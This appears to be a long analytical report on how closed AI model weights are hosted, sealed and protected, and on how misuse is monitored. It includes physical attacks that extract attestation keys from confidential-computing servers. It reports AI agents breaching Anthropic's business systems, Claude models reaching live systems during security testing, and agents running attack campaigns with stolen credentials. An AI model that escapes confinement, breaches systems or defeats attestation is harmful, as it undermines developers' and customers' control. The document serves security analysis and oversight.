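One document in the same release included a request for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports OpenAI's response that this was an early draft, that it had rejected the wording and that the signed contract did not include it. A government lawyer confirmed to The Intercept that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. The documents are good evidence that the Pentagon wanted such a version, but they don't establish whether the signed contract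 provided for one.

#### Google's classified service

Google's agreement, from April 2026, appears to give the Pentagon more control over safeguards. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reported that Google had agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. Such adjustments could range from loosening a filter to retraining the model. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* reported that the contract also denies Google any right to "control or veto" lawful government decisions. Both details come from press reports, because neither side has published the contract.

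Members of Congress have also had trouble getting answers. In July 2026, Senator Warren's office complained in its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* that the Pentagon had released "no meaningful information" about the contractual limits on these tools.

### Governments outside the United States

Singapore is the clearest example outside the US. Google Distributed Cloud runs on machines in a customer's own data centre. When Google made Gemini generally available on it, the early adopters included three Singaporean agencies: GovTech, which builds the government's digital services; the Home Team Science and Technology Agency, which serves the police and other security services; and the Centre for Strategic Infocomm Technologies, which works on defence technology. SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers* also lists the Japanese telecoms company KDDI and the company Liquid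 C2 as early adopters.

Google offered an air-gapped version and a preview of a connected one, but did not specify in the announcement which customers had which version. Google would not be able to see prompts live in an air-gapped installation. In a connected one, what it could see would depend on the contract and on what the system sends back. Google included confidential computing, so the agencies probably have the machines on site but cannot read the weights. An official at the Home Team agency called the service a "managed platform", which suggests that Google or a partner helps run it.

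Several governments want AI systems that stay under national control, but a local data centre doesn't guarantee that. If the Azure version of Claude moved to another country, for instance, Anthropic would still operate it. A government that wants control needs to know who can log in, who holds the encryption keys and which country's laws bind the operator.

Intelligence agencies are likely to disclose even less. The reporter Poulson writes in *OpenAI contract with US Cyber Command* that Anthropic has collaborated with the US Central Intelligence Agency and Australia's Office of National Intelligence since at least late 2023. This could mean testing, advice or a working installation, so the claim doesn't establish that either agency has a copy.

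## Closed models inside customers' own data centres

Private companies can now run a closed model on their own premises too. Google has offered this since 2025, and Amazon announced it for Claude and OpenAI models in December 2026. Both companies use sealed deployments, in which the model runs in the customer's building but the customer cannot read the weights. Some smaller developers, such as Mistral and Cohere, license weights directly to business customers.

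### Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud

Google announced in April 2025 that it would bring Gemini to Google Distributed Cloud, its range of systems for customers' own sites. *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises* (Shirodkar, 2025) describes the intended customers as organisations that had been limited to open-source models because regulation or the volume of their data required them to keep it on site. TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* called Gemini the first closed frontier model that businesses could run on their premises, and noted that Anthropic and OpenAI did not offer this for their latest models. OpenAI had agreed in January to install a model at Los Alamos, but this was an arrangement with one laboratory, not a product.

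The air-gapped version of the system runs on machines that Google supplies. Sambi (2026) explains in *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* that the connected version runs on the customer's own hardware while Google manages the software. One early customer is Samsung SDS, the Samsung group's IT services company. Its chief executive, Junhee Lee, said the company uses Gemini on its own sites to analyse factory data, predict when machines will need maintenance and check quality.

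Google's standard package for serving Gemini on a connected installation runs on a single Dell server with two Intel processors and eight Nvidia H200 graphics processors, according to Google Cloud. The eight graphics processors have about 1.1 terabytes of memory between them, so the model must be small enough to run on one machine. In June 2026, the package offered only a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled "128k", which probably means it can handle about 128,000 tokens at once. Flash models are smaller and faster than Google's Pro models, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was about a year old. In April, Sambi had announced a preview of newer Flash models for connected sites, on more recent Nvidia processors.

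Cirrascale, a small cloud company, has sold Gemini on a single eight-processor server since April 2026. It offers connected and air-gapped installations and looks after the system for the customer. It advertises Gemini's long context windows (the amount of text a model can handle at once) with "no capability compromise", which seems inconsistent with a 128k-token limit unless Cirrascale has a different version. Cirrascale says in one place that Gemini runs inside the customer's environment and in another that it runs inside "Cirrascale infrastructure", so some of these servers may be in Cirrascale's buildings. That would make it one more company that houses a copy of Gemini.

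### Claude and OpenAI models in AWS AI Factories

Amazon launched AI Factories in December 2025 (AWS, 2025). An AI Factory is a set of Amazon's own machines, with much of its cloud software, that Amazon installs in a customer's data centre. Amazon added Claude a year later at its re:Invent conference. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic bring Claude on-premises via AI Factories* (2026) is dated 2 December, but KBY Technologies' *Claude On Premises* (2026) puts the announcement on 1 December.

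Wheatley (2026) reports in *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* that customers can get Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, and in some places Claude Fable. Fable is Anthropic's most capable generally available line, so some customers could soon run one of the best models in the world in their own data centres. In June, Google's single-server package offered only an older Flash model.

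Amazon is also adding OpenAI models, according to Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) and Boero's *Pour la première fois, Claude d'Anthropic peut tourner dans le data center* (2026). Business Quarter doesn't name the models, so it is unclear whether they include GPT-6 Astra, which Amazon already runs in its own data centres. Business Quarter also reports that the choice of models will vary by country.

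Amazon says three customers are "looking to bring Claude on-premises": the Turkish bank Akbank, the Brazilian legal technology company Forlex and the Brazilian energy company Petrobras. Wheatley reports that Akbank is already using Claude this way for customer support and risk management, but Amazon's description is probably more reliable. AWS estimates that an AI Factory takes three to six months to deploy after the customer prepares the building and hands it over. Customers who started at the announcement would therefore have Claude in March 2027 at the earliest, though one that already had an AI Factory could get it sooner.

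### Who owns, runs and repairs the machines

| | Google, connected | Google, air-gapped | AWS AI Factory | Direct licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the machines | Customer, to Google's specification | Google | Amazon | Customer |
| Who manages the software | Google | Unclear | Amazon | Customer |
| Who repairs the hardware | Customer | Unclear | Amazon | Customer |
| Link to the outside | Constant | None in normal use | To an Amazon cloud region | None needed |
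| Can the customer read the weights? | No, while the seal holds | No, while the seal holds | No, while the seal holds | Usually |

A customer who wants the connected version of Gemini must buy and install a server that exactly matches Google's specification, then give Google the server's identification numbers. A Google technician visits to install the software. After that, the customer maintains the hardware and Google manages the software, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*. The customer's technicians may therefore have good reason to open a machine containing model weights they are not allowed to read.

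Amazon does much more of the work itself. The customer provides space, power and cooling, and only Amazon's staff may operate the infrastructure. Customers can ask Amazon to restrict this work to people of a certain nationality or with a security clearance. Amazon presumably owns the equipment, though the customer controls the building.

The number of AI Factories will differ from the number of organisations that use them. Several organisations, such as the agencies in a national AI programme, can share one and have separate accounts. A customer can also put an AI Factory in space rented from a data-centre company, which would then have the model's weights on its property without being a customer for the model.

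### Direct licences

The French developer Mistral and the Canadian developer Cohere have long sold models to businesses that want to run them on their own machines. When Mistral launched Mistral Medium 3 in May 2025, it kept the weights private but said business customers could host the model themselves on as few as four graphics processors. Cohere offers private deployments in the customer's data centre or cloud account. It has also published the weights of some models, including Command A, for anyone to download for non-commercial use, but businesses need a licence to use them commercially.

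The customer runs these models on ordinary machines that it administers, so it can usually read, copy and retrain the weights. The licence may forbid copying or retraining, but to enforce it the developer would have to discover the breach and then go to court.

Mistral and Cohere are probably more willing to risk theft because their models are not the most capable ones available. A stolen copy would give a criminal little that the best open-weight models don't already offer, so the main loss would be commercial. Anthropic and OpenAI have more to lose, which helps to explain why they waited for sealed installations. Competition from open-weight models probably also pushed them to allow on-premises deployment.

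### How a sealed installation protects the weights

The developer has to put the weights on a machine in somebody else's building and let that machine use them, without letting the people around it read them. Google relies on confidential computing and remote attestation. AWS engineers have demonstrated a similar way to protect a model, described in a write-up of a talk, *AWS re:Invent 2025*. Together they suggest roughly this sequence:

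1. The developer encrypts the weights with a data key. It then encrypts the data key with a master key that never leaves its own key service. This is envelope encryption. The customer's site receives only an unreadable file and a locked key.
2. The server starts a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor keeps encrypted.
3. As the virtual machine loads its software, a security component records each part in turn. It calculates each new value from the old one, as new value = H(old value, next part), where H is a function that gives a completely different result if anything in its input changes. The final value therefore depends on every part and on the order in which they load.
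4. The server signs this record with a secret that only genuine hardware should have. If the record matches the approved software, the developer's attestation service releases the data key in a form that only this virtual machine can read.
5. The virtual machine decrypts the weights inside protected memory, loads them onto the graphics processors and starts to answer prompts.

The sequence ties the key to the software as well as the machine. If a customer adds a tool that copies memory, the final value in step 3 changes and the server gets no key.

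Cutting the power also protects the weights. Ordinary computer memory loses its contents without electricity, so the data key and the readable weights disappear, leaving at most the encrypted file. The full title of *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* adds that the model will "vanish when you pull the plug". The article compares the server to a vault from which nobody, including the customer, can extract the weights. A thief who unplugs and steals the server should therefore be unable to use the model.

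#### What "zero operator access" covers

Amazon calls the protection in AI Factories "Zero Operator Access" and attributes it to Nitro v7, the newest generation of its Nitro hardware. Amazon says Nitro v7 extends this protection to Trainium, its own AI chips, and to Nvidia's graphics processors, and meets Anthropic's security requirements. Neither Amazon nor Anthropic specifies those requirements in the announcement.

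As on Bedrock, the phrase is mainly a promise about customers' prompts and answers, and it implies protection for the weights less directly. Google has to assume that the customer administers the server, so it needs the processor to keep the customer out. In an AI Factory, Amazon runs the machines that run Claude, so the customer has no login to them. Amazon's design also stops its own engineers from logging in.

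NCC Group reviewed Nitro for Amazon in late 2022, four years before Nitro v7 (Redford 2023, *Public Report*). A review of this kind assesses whether the design supports the company's claims, but doesn't involve trying to break into a running machine. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claude on-premises*, looked for an independent check of the protection in AI Factories and found none. When chief executive Matt Garman launched Nitro v7, which has four times the network bandwidth of its predecessor, he spoke mostly about speed (Haranas 2026, *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*).

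According to AWS (2026), the service terms include the restrictions on operator access, so a customer could take legal action if Amazon broke them. That gives Amazon a reason to be careful, but it doesn't show how hard the system is to attack.

### Physical attacks on the hardware

Confidential computing works best against software attacks. It is much weaker against someone who can connect equipment to the server's memory, as a customer can when the server is on its own site. In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three attacks that work this way.

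| Attack | Researchers | Memory type | Cost of equipment | What it defeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | KU Leuven, University of Birmingham and others | DDR4 (older) | About $50 | Memory protection on Intel and AMD servers |
| WireTap | Georgia Tech and Purdue University | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Intel's remote attestation |
| TEE.fail | Georgia Tech, Purdue University and others | DDR5 (current) | Under $1,000 | Memory protection and attestation on Intel and AMD servers |

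The attestation results are the most serious for sealed models. WireTap and TEE.fail recovered the secret keys that processors use to sign proof that they are genuine. A developer that trusts a signature made with a stolen key could release its model's decryption key to an unprotected machine. TEE.fail also showed that attackers could undermine confidential computing on Nvidia's graphics processors, which depends on a trustworthy main processor.

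Intel and AMD replied that they do not claim their products prevent attacks of this kind, because the attacker needs physical access to the machine. AMD said it had no plans to release a fix. The companies' position makes sense in a public cloud, where the cloud company guards the building and customers never get near the servers. It is much less reassuring when the server is in the customer's building and the customer is the party the seal must keep out.

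Google's standard server has DDR5 memory and uses Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) for attestation, so TEE.fail is the most relevant of the three. The researchers did not test Google's installation, and their work doesn't show that anyone has stolen a commercial model this way. Google collects each server's identification numbers before installation. Accepting signatures only from registered machines would limit what an attacker could do with a key taken from another server. But Google doesn't explain in its public documentation whether it does this, or how it would detect tampering with a registered machine.

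None of the three attacks targeted Nitro, which uses Amazon's own security chips, so they are not evidence for or against Amazon's claims. Amazon's main advantage is probably that its own staff maintain the machines and that it inspects the data centre before installing anything. Still, KBY Technologies points out that Amazon's staff and the customer's staff will share a building, and advises customers to agree on rules for access and escorts. Anthropic also has an interest in those rules, since anyone who can reach the machines unsupervised might try to tamper with them.

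The equipment is so cheap that the cost of the attack will not stop anyone who wants a model worth billions of dollars. The remaining obstacles are expertise, unsupervised time with the machine and the risk of getting caught. These probably deter a bank, which would lose its supplier and face a lawsuit, but they would do less to stop an intelligence service that had recruited one of the bank's technicians. The seal therefore protects well against ordinary customers and careless employees, but less well against the attackers that developers worry about most.

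### Updates and withdrawal

#### Connected sites

Google's connected server exchanges a regular signal, or heartbeat, with Google. If the signal stops for more than 30 minutes, the virtual machines that contain the model shut down until it returns. Google designed the heartbeat to keep checking that nobody has altered the software, a process called attestation. Google can also use it to withdraw the model, since a server that fails attestation stops working within about half an hour. However, the customer's model also stops during any internet failure that lasts more than 30 minutes, so a factory that uses Gemini for quality control would need a backup.

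An AI Factory also depends on an outside connection, though Amazon has published less about it. Customers manage the AI Factory through the ordinary Amazon cloud region it belongs to, but prompts and answers stay on site unless the customer sends them elsewhere. Cornelißen found that neither Amazon nor Anthropic describes a way to run an AI Factory without an outside connection. New models arrive as they appear in Amazon's cloud regions, and the suppliers decide which countries get them. Amazon could therefore probably replace or remove a version of Claude at a customer's site, much as it can in its own data centres.

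#### Air-gapped sites

With no connection, the developer can't send an update or check that the machine is still sealed. Driggers, quoted in *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server*, says the server has to connect back to Google to load a new model, but only briefly and through a private line. A customer that refuses any connection would need somebody to bring the new model in, as OpenAI's staff did at Los Alamos.

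An isolated copy's safeguards become outdated along with its model. If researchers find a way around the model's refusals, the developer can change the filters on its own service within hours, but the isolated copy keeps the weakness until its next update, which might be months away. The same applies to flaws in the security software that protects the weights.

Withdrawing the model is harder still. The developer can refuse to supply updates, but the existing copy will keep working until it loses power or reaches an expiry date. To enforce an expiry date, the sealed software would check a trusted clock and stop when its licence ran out, unless someone supplied a renewal.

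A dishonest or sanctioned customer can keep using the model until its licence expires. If the developer cut off a customer the day after renewing a 90-day licence, the customer would have 89 days left, compared with half an hour on Google's connected server. A one-week licence would reduce that to six days but would require a visit or a brief connection every week, and any delay would stop the model for an honest customer. A military or emergency service might not accept that.

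It is not publicly clear whether Google's air-gapped installations have such an expiry date. Google supplies the hardware, so it could ask for the machines back, but it would need the customer's cooperation or a court that can compel it. If the decryption key exists only in memory, a restart or power failure would also lock the model until someone supplied the key again. But a site that had to contact Google after every power failure would not be very isolated, so some installations probably store a protected copy of the key in local hardware. Those installations could restart by themselves, but their models would be harder to withdraw.

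### What the seal does not protect

Sealing stops people from copying the weights but does little to control what they do with the model once they can query it. The customer chooses which accounts may use an AI Factory, so Anthropic may not know who is querying the model, and it cannot see their prompts because those stay on site.

But attestation can protect some safeguards along with the weights. If the developer includes its filters in the approved software, a customer who removes them changes the recorded value and loses the key. Under a direct licence, the customer can choose not to run the filter. SC Media reports that Google's on-premises version integrates "safety controls" but doesn't describe them, so it is unclear whether Google uses attestation this way.

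The seal also doesn't stop a customer from collecting a large number of the model's answers and training another model on them. Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using the answers to build competing models. On its own service, a developer might notice an account that sends unusually many requests. An AI Factory gives the customer dedicated processors, and the developer would have to enforce the rule there without seeing the traffic.

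## Security assessments and known leaks of model weights

Every host, government site and sealed installation adds a copy of a model's weights that somebody has to protect. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, is the main public benchmark for that protection. It describes five levels of security and 38 ways to steal weights. In the two best-known leaks, of a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024, the developer had already given the files to outsiders. Several security incidents in 2026 involved developers or their partners, but there is no public evidence that anyone gained access to the weights.

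### RAND's five security levels

The RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. They sorted attackers into five groups by resources and skill, then worked out the level of security a developer would need to stop each group. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of measures |
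|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encrypted weights, logs of who opened them |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights kept only on servers, with stronger encryption than at SL1 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A few central copies that no employee can read directly; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state-backed groups | Confidential computing, hardware limits on outgoing data; four layers |
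| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Stored weights on a completely isolated network, supervised access; eight layers |

RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5. Ordinary security products could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state, and some of the equipment SL5 requires did not exist.

The 38 routes range from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery, tampering with suppliers' products and armed break-ins. Attackers have already used the great majority of them against other kinds of organisations. The experts scored each route from 1 to 5 for how likely a single operation was to succeed against a technology company with only basic defences. Eight routes scored 1 for the three weaker groups of attackers but higher for states. A company well defended against criminals may therefore never have considered those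 eight.

The experts largely agreed about what would stop weaker attackers but disagreed sharply about what would stop states. Some thought SL3 would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The upper levels are therefore informed guesses, and nobody has tested them against the attackers they are meant to stop.

One of the disputed measures is a limit on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. A thief could copy a one-terabyte model in a little over two hours at one gigabit per second, but would need about three months at one megabit per second, which gives the developer much longer to notice. Some of RAND's experts considered such limits extremely useful, but others expected them to obstruct legitimate work without stopping thieves. The limits also don't stop a thief from carrying the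 disks out of the building, so encryption matters more at a customer's site.

### Hosts and customers' sites

RAND addressed its measures to developers, but it counted on-premises deployment among five settings that need protection, along with training, research, the developer's own use and public API access. Its security levels (SLs) are voluntary, though a developer that wanted to meet one would have to set requirements for its partners. From SL2, suppliers must comply with the developer's security requirements, and at SL3 their security should match the developer's own.

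A large cloud company can easily meet the lower levels. Its guarded data centres satisfy RAND's physical requirements for SL2. SL3 is harder because the weights must be kept on machines that the developer shares with no other organisation, in a part of the cloud reserved for sensitive data. RAND's example is Amazon's GovCloud rather than its standard cloud.

Customers' own data centres fit SL3 less well. At that level, the developer or a high-quality security firm, not the building's owner, should guard the building and sweep it for intruders about every hour and for unauthorised devices about once a month. A bank with a sealed installation normally guards its own building, so it would have to accept an unusual arrangement. Amazon inspects a customer's data centre before installing an AI Factory, but a single inspection is much weaker than continuous control.

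More copies also make a model easier to steal, even if the developer's own security is excellent, because a thief needs only one and can target the least protected. RAND lists additional, less secure copies as a separate way to steal weights. Each host also adds its own administrators, and RAND's experts disagreed about how many people even a single developer could safely trust with the weights. Some wanted to cut the number to a few dozen at most, while others considered this unnecessary or impossible.

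The risk also depends on where a copy is kept. RAND's assessment of state attackers mostly assumes a foreign government working in secret, but a government can act more directly on its own territory. During the 2021 coup in Myanmar, soldiers broke into data centres across the country and held employees who resisted at gunpoint. Installing models in many countries exposes a developer to more governments that could do something similar, though an encrypted installation might lock itself before they could read anything.

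### What Anthropic has promised

Anthropic's commitments are a useful test of how far such standards reach, because Amazon and Google run its models and customers will soon host them too. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, first published in 2023, promised stronger protection for more dangerous models. One tier, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), includes a standard for protecting weights from theft. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the first release under that tier, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025.

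That month, Anthropic also narrowed the standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders. It had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning insiders who work for a government. RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, so Anthropic's standard was weaker on this point. The change might matter even more for hosted models, because a cloud company's most privileged engineers are sophisticated almost by definition, if Anthropic counts them as insiders at all.

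Earlier versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* appear to have covered partners indirectly, by requiring Anthropic to document how a model would stay protected on a partner's systems. This gave Anthropic a reason to question its hosts closely about security, but only their contracts bind the hosts themselves.

In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) rewrote the policy, which it calls a voluntary framework. The version in force since 8 July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), consists mainly of recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap and rules for regular risk reports. An appendix has notes on the old safety levels. The rules provide for outside reviewers, who could in principle examine how well hosts protect the weights, and for redactions, which might keep the reviewers' findings from the public.

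Anthropic has since tightened security on its own systems. In July 2026 it disclosed that Claude models had entered real computer systems in three incidents during security testing. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a configuration mistake gave the models internet access in an outside company's test environment that was meant to keep them offline. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reported that Anthropic then reduced the number of people with permanent access to systems that hold weights and blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters unless specifically allowed. Both steps resemble RAND's recommendations, but they apply to Anthropic's own infrastructure, and the original mistake was in a partner's.

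Outside judgements of developers' security are much vaguer than RAND's levels. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), a follow-up about protecting research ideas, says most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower levels, but this is an impression of the industry and is not based on inspecting any company. RAND warned in 2024 that deciding whether a real system meets a given level is difficult and controversial. Even a reliable rating of Anthropic or OpenAI would not cover Amazon or a bank unless the assessors visited them too.

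### Two restricted models that escaped

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and gave the weights to researchers who applied for access. In March, somebody posted the files publicly. Meta had relied on every approved researcher to keep the files private, and it could not recall them once a copy was on the open internet.

In January 2024, an employee of a customer with early access to one of the French company Mistral's models leaked it. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak and described the file as a compressed, watermarked copy of an old model. A watermark is a hidden mark that can help identify where a file came from, but it doesn't stop people who download the file from using it. News coverage at the time put the model's performance close to that of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model.

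RAND cites both episodes and concludes that at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time had leaked irreversibly. In both cases the developer had sent readable weights to people outside the company, so no one had to defeat its security.

The Mistral leak is the closest precedent for on-premises deals. It applies most directly to the licences that Mistral and Cohere sell to businesses, under which one disobedient employee could publish the weights. In a sealed installation, that employee would first have to break the seal. The leak is therefore good evidence that contracts alone don't keep weights private, but it doesn't show how well a seal works.

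No confirmed theft of a leading closed model's weights appears to have become public since then.

### Incidents in 2026 that did not reach the weights

#### A restricted model and a contractor's login

In April 2026, outsiders used Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered to only about 50 organisations. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that a small group from a private online forum gained access on the day Anthropic announced the model. One member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group used that person's credentials and information from a data breach at Mercor, an AI recruiting and training company, to find where the model was running.

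The group had been using the unreleased Anthropic model for about two weeks when Bloomberg published its story. Bloomberg's source said the group had avoided cybersecurity tasks, reportedly to escape detection, and could also use other unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no sign that the activity went beyond the vendor's systems. Screenshots and a live demonstration supported the source's account of the access, but there is less evidence for the claim about other models.

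The group could query Mythos but had no copy of it, so Anthropic could end the access by closing the account. Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, concluded that "access controls are a policy, not an architecture". His company sells an alternative kind of defence, but the episode supports his view, because the group got in through a supplier even though Anthropic had chosen its customers carefully.

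#### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic

In October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral reported that its AI agents had gained access to Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. Abdullahi (2026), in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*, traces the entry to third-party software. According to Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, the agents reached sales, personnel and IT systems. They saw meeting notes, details of pay and job offers, and internal messages, among other information.

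Anthropic said that the researchers had not reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. It also said that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it closed the access the same day (summarised in AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours*, 2026). The two companies disagree about how serious the intrusion was and whether Cathedral followed Anthropic's rules for security researchers.

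If Anthropic's account is right, the separation between its office systems and its weights held. But a real thief could have used the same access to target staff, because internal messages and personnel records can show who works on the systems that hold the weights and what might persuade or frighten them. That information makes bribery, extortion and deceptive messages to staff easier, and RAND treats each of these as a separate route to the weights.

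#### The recording device at OpenAI

US authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October 2026 and accused him of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to prosecutors, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), OpenAI staff found the device around 30 September, plugged into the back of a television, where it had probably been for two days. Prosecutors say the engineer had no permission to use the room, and that security staff later found a similar device in a bag with his wallet and identity card. The defence has asked the public to withhold judgment.

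OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026). ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reported that officials believe the device was meant to record conversations about the company's technology. Research methods are easier to steal that way than weights are. RAND's 2026 follow-up pointed out that a brief conversation can give away a valuable idea, whereas a terabyte of weights is too much to convey in speech. However, the employee charged had worked at OpenAI for more than a year, and RAND's experts agreed that insiders were a significant risk to weights too.

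#### Stolen accounts and copied answers

Thieves also take over ordinary customers' access. In August 2026 Anthropic locked some users out of their Claude accounts after thieves hijacked their login sessions (Zorz, 2026, *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions*). The thieves used infostealers, programs that collect passwords and other login data from an infected computer. A stolen session often lets a thief use the account without the password. As with Mythos, the thief can only query the model, and the developer can cut off the account once it notices.

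Companies can also copy some of a model's abilities from its answers, without access to the weights. In September 2026 three US agencies, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA, accused six AI companies based in China of doing this on a large scale with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models (eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026)). The method, called distillation, normally produces a weaker model than the original, and the copier must keep collecting answers to keep up. RAND defines theft broadly enough to include distillation among its 38 routes.

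### Thefts that nobody reports

These cases suggest that model weights often leak through partners, suppliers and insiders, but the cases are a skewed sample. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks became public because somebody posted the files. An intelligence agency or a rival company would keep a stolen model to itself, and nothing would appear to be missing because the developer would still have its own copy. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Such attackers usually stay inside a network for years before anyone discovers them.

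The lack of a confirmed theft is therefore weak evidence that no state has a leading closed model's weights. It is much better evidence that nobody has stolen and published such a model, because thousands of people would soon have noticed and tested the files. The known cases also can't be used to calculate a rate of theft, which would require knowing how many thefts went undetected and how many organisations hold readable copies. Developers don't publish the number of organisations, even where they know it.

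## Who can see misuse when customers keep their data

People who misuse a closed model through a customer's account, whether they stole the login or work for the customer, leave records of their prompts and the model's answers. Until June 2026, many large customers had zero data retention, so the provider deleted those records at once. Anthropic then ended this arrangement for its most capable models. By late November, Anthropic and OpenAI had both begun to offer a compromise in which the customer stores the records and the developer's software reads them, but its staff do not.

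### Why detection needs records

Many of the requests that make up an attack look ordinary on their own. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave an example in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. Someone might ask about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, then about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. A system administrator could have good reason to ask any of these questions, but together they look more like preparation for a break-in.

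AI agents can spread an attack even more widely. In September 2026, Anthropic described an operation against about 50 organisations in which one agent delegated attack tasks to others and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*).

Monitoring software has to store some data between requests to catch such patterns, but not necessarily the full text. Even for customers with zero data retention, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers to enforce its usage policy. But those results cover only what the classifiers were looking for at the time. If investigators later learn of a new sign of attack, they can search stored text for it but can learn little from old classifier results.

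It is less clear how long the records need to last. Anthropic chose 30 days, but Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the company argued only for "a meaningful period of time", not that number.

### Why banks, hospitals and law firms object

A bank that lets Anthropic store its prompts has to treat Anthropic as another company that holds its customers' information. Businesses told Anthropic that this meant notifying all those customers, rewriting contracts and meeting internal rules on how to store and audit the data. Many of them also work under rules about who may read certain material, such as privileged legal documents, non-public financial information and reports on drug safety, so a lawyer, for example, can't easily let someone at an AI company read a client's papers. US hospitals need a special agreement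 with any supplier that handles patients' records, and Anthropic's agreement covers its most capable models only in certain configurations.

Under Anthropic's retention rules, its staff can't read stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in controlled circumstances, such as when an automated system flags possible harm, and can't alter the log of what they opened. These are sensible protections against snooping by employees, but the text is still held by an outside company, which is what the customers' rules restrict.

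Most of these customers did not object to monitoring, but they wanted their own staff to do the reviewing, because those staff already have the training and clearance. Banks, for example, have long watched their employees for signs of fraud or theft, and they wanted help doing the same for AI agents. A company that can't accept any outside provider can run an open-weight model instead.

### The dispute in 2026

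On 9 June Anthropic named Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as its first "Covered Models", which are models it considers substantially more capable and riskier if misused. The two share the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards, especially on cyber and biological subjects, and is on general sale. Anthropic has since added versions 5.1 and 5.2 of both.

The 30-day rule applied on every platform that offered the models, including Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. On Microsoft's cloud, for example, a customer with zero data retention had to open a separate subscription to use the models. Customers could keep zero data retention if they stayed with Anthropic's other models.

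The rule changed nothing for most users. Anthropic already stored conversations from its consumer apps, and OpenAI stores the prompts and answers of ordinary API customers for up to 30 days by default. Customers have always had to apply for zero data retention. Even with zero retention, OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, because US law requires it to report them. Its fine-tuning service doesn't qualify for zero retention, so OpenAI keeps uploaded training examples until the customer deletes them.

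In a risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, "especially if competitors do not follow", but called the rule essential.

OpenAI did not follow, and on 19 August it previewed a system called Private Safety Processing and promised to keep offering zero retention. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), it criticised, without naming anyone, recent deployments that had required customers to let their provider keep sensitive content.

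On 1 September Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) described this as a retreat after pushback from businesses and noted that it came shortly after OpenAI's preview. Customers' objections probably influenced the design more than the preview did. Anthropic says it worked with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators class as globally important, and Help Net Security reports that eight members of a group representing large US banks and other critical companies spent months on the system. That work must have started well before 19 August. OpenAI's preview may have influenced when Anthropic announced the system and what it offered in the meantime.

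Until the new system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1, and later 5.2, with zero data retention for their own internal applications. For nearly three months at least, Anthropic gave up monitoring these customers in the way it had just called essential. Its filters still checked each request as it arrived, and Anthropic may have judged that large, known companies were unlikely to misuse the model. Even so, commercial pressure clearly affected how far it applied the monitoring.

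#### How far the systems have reached

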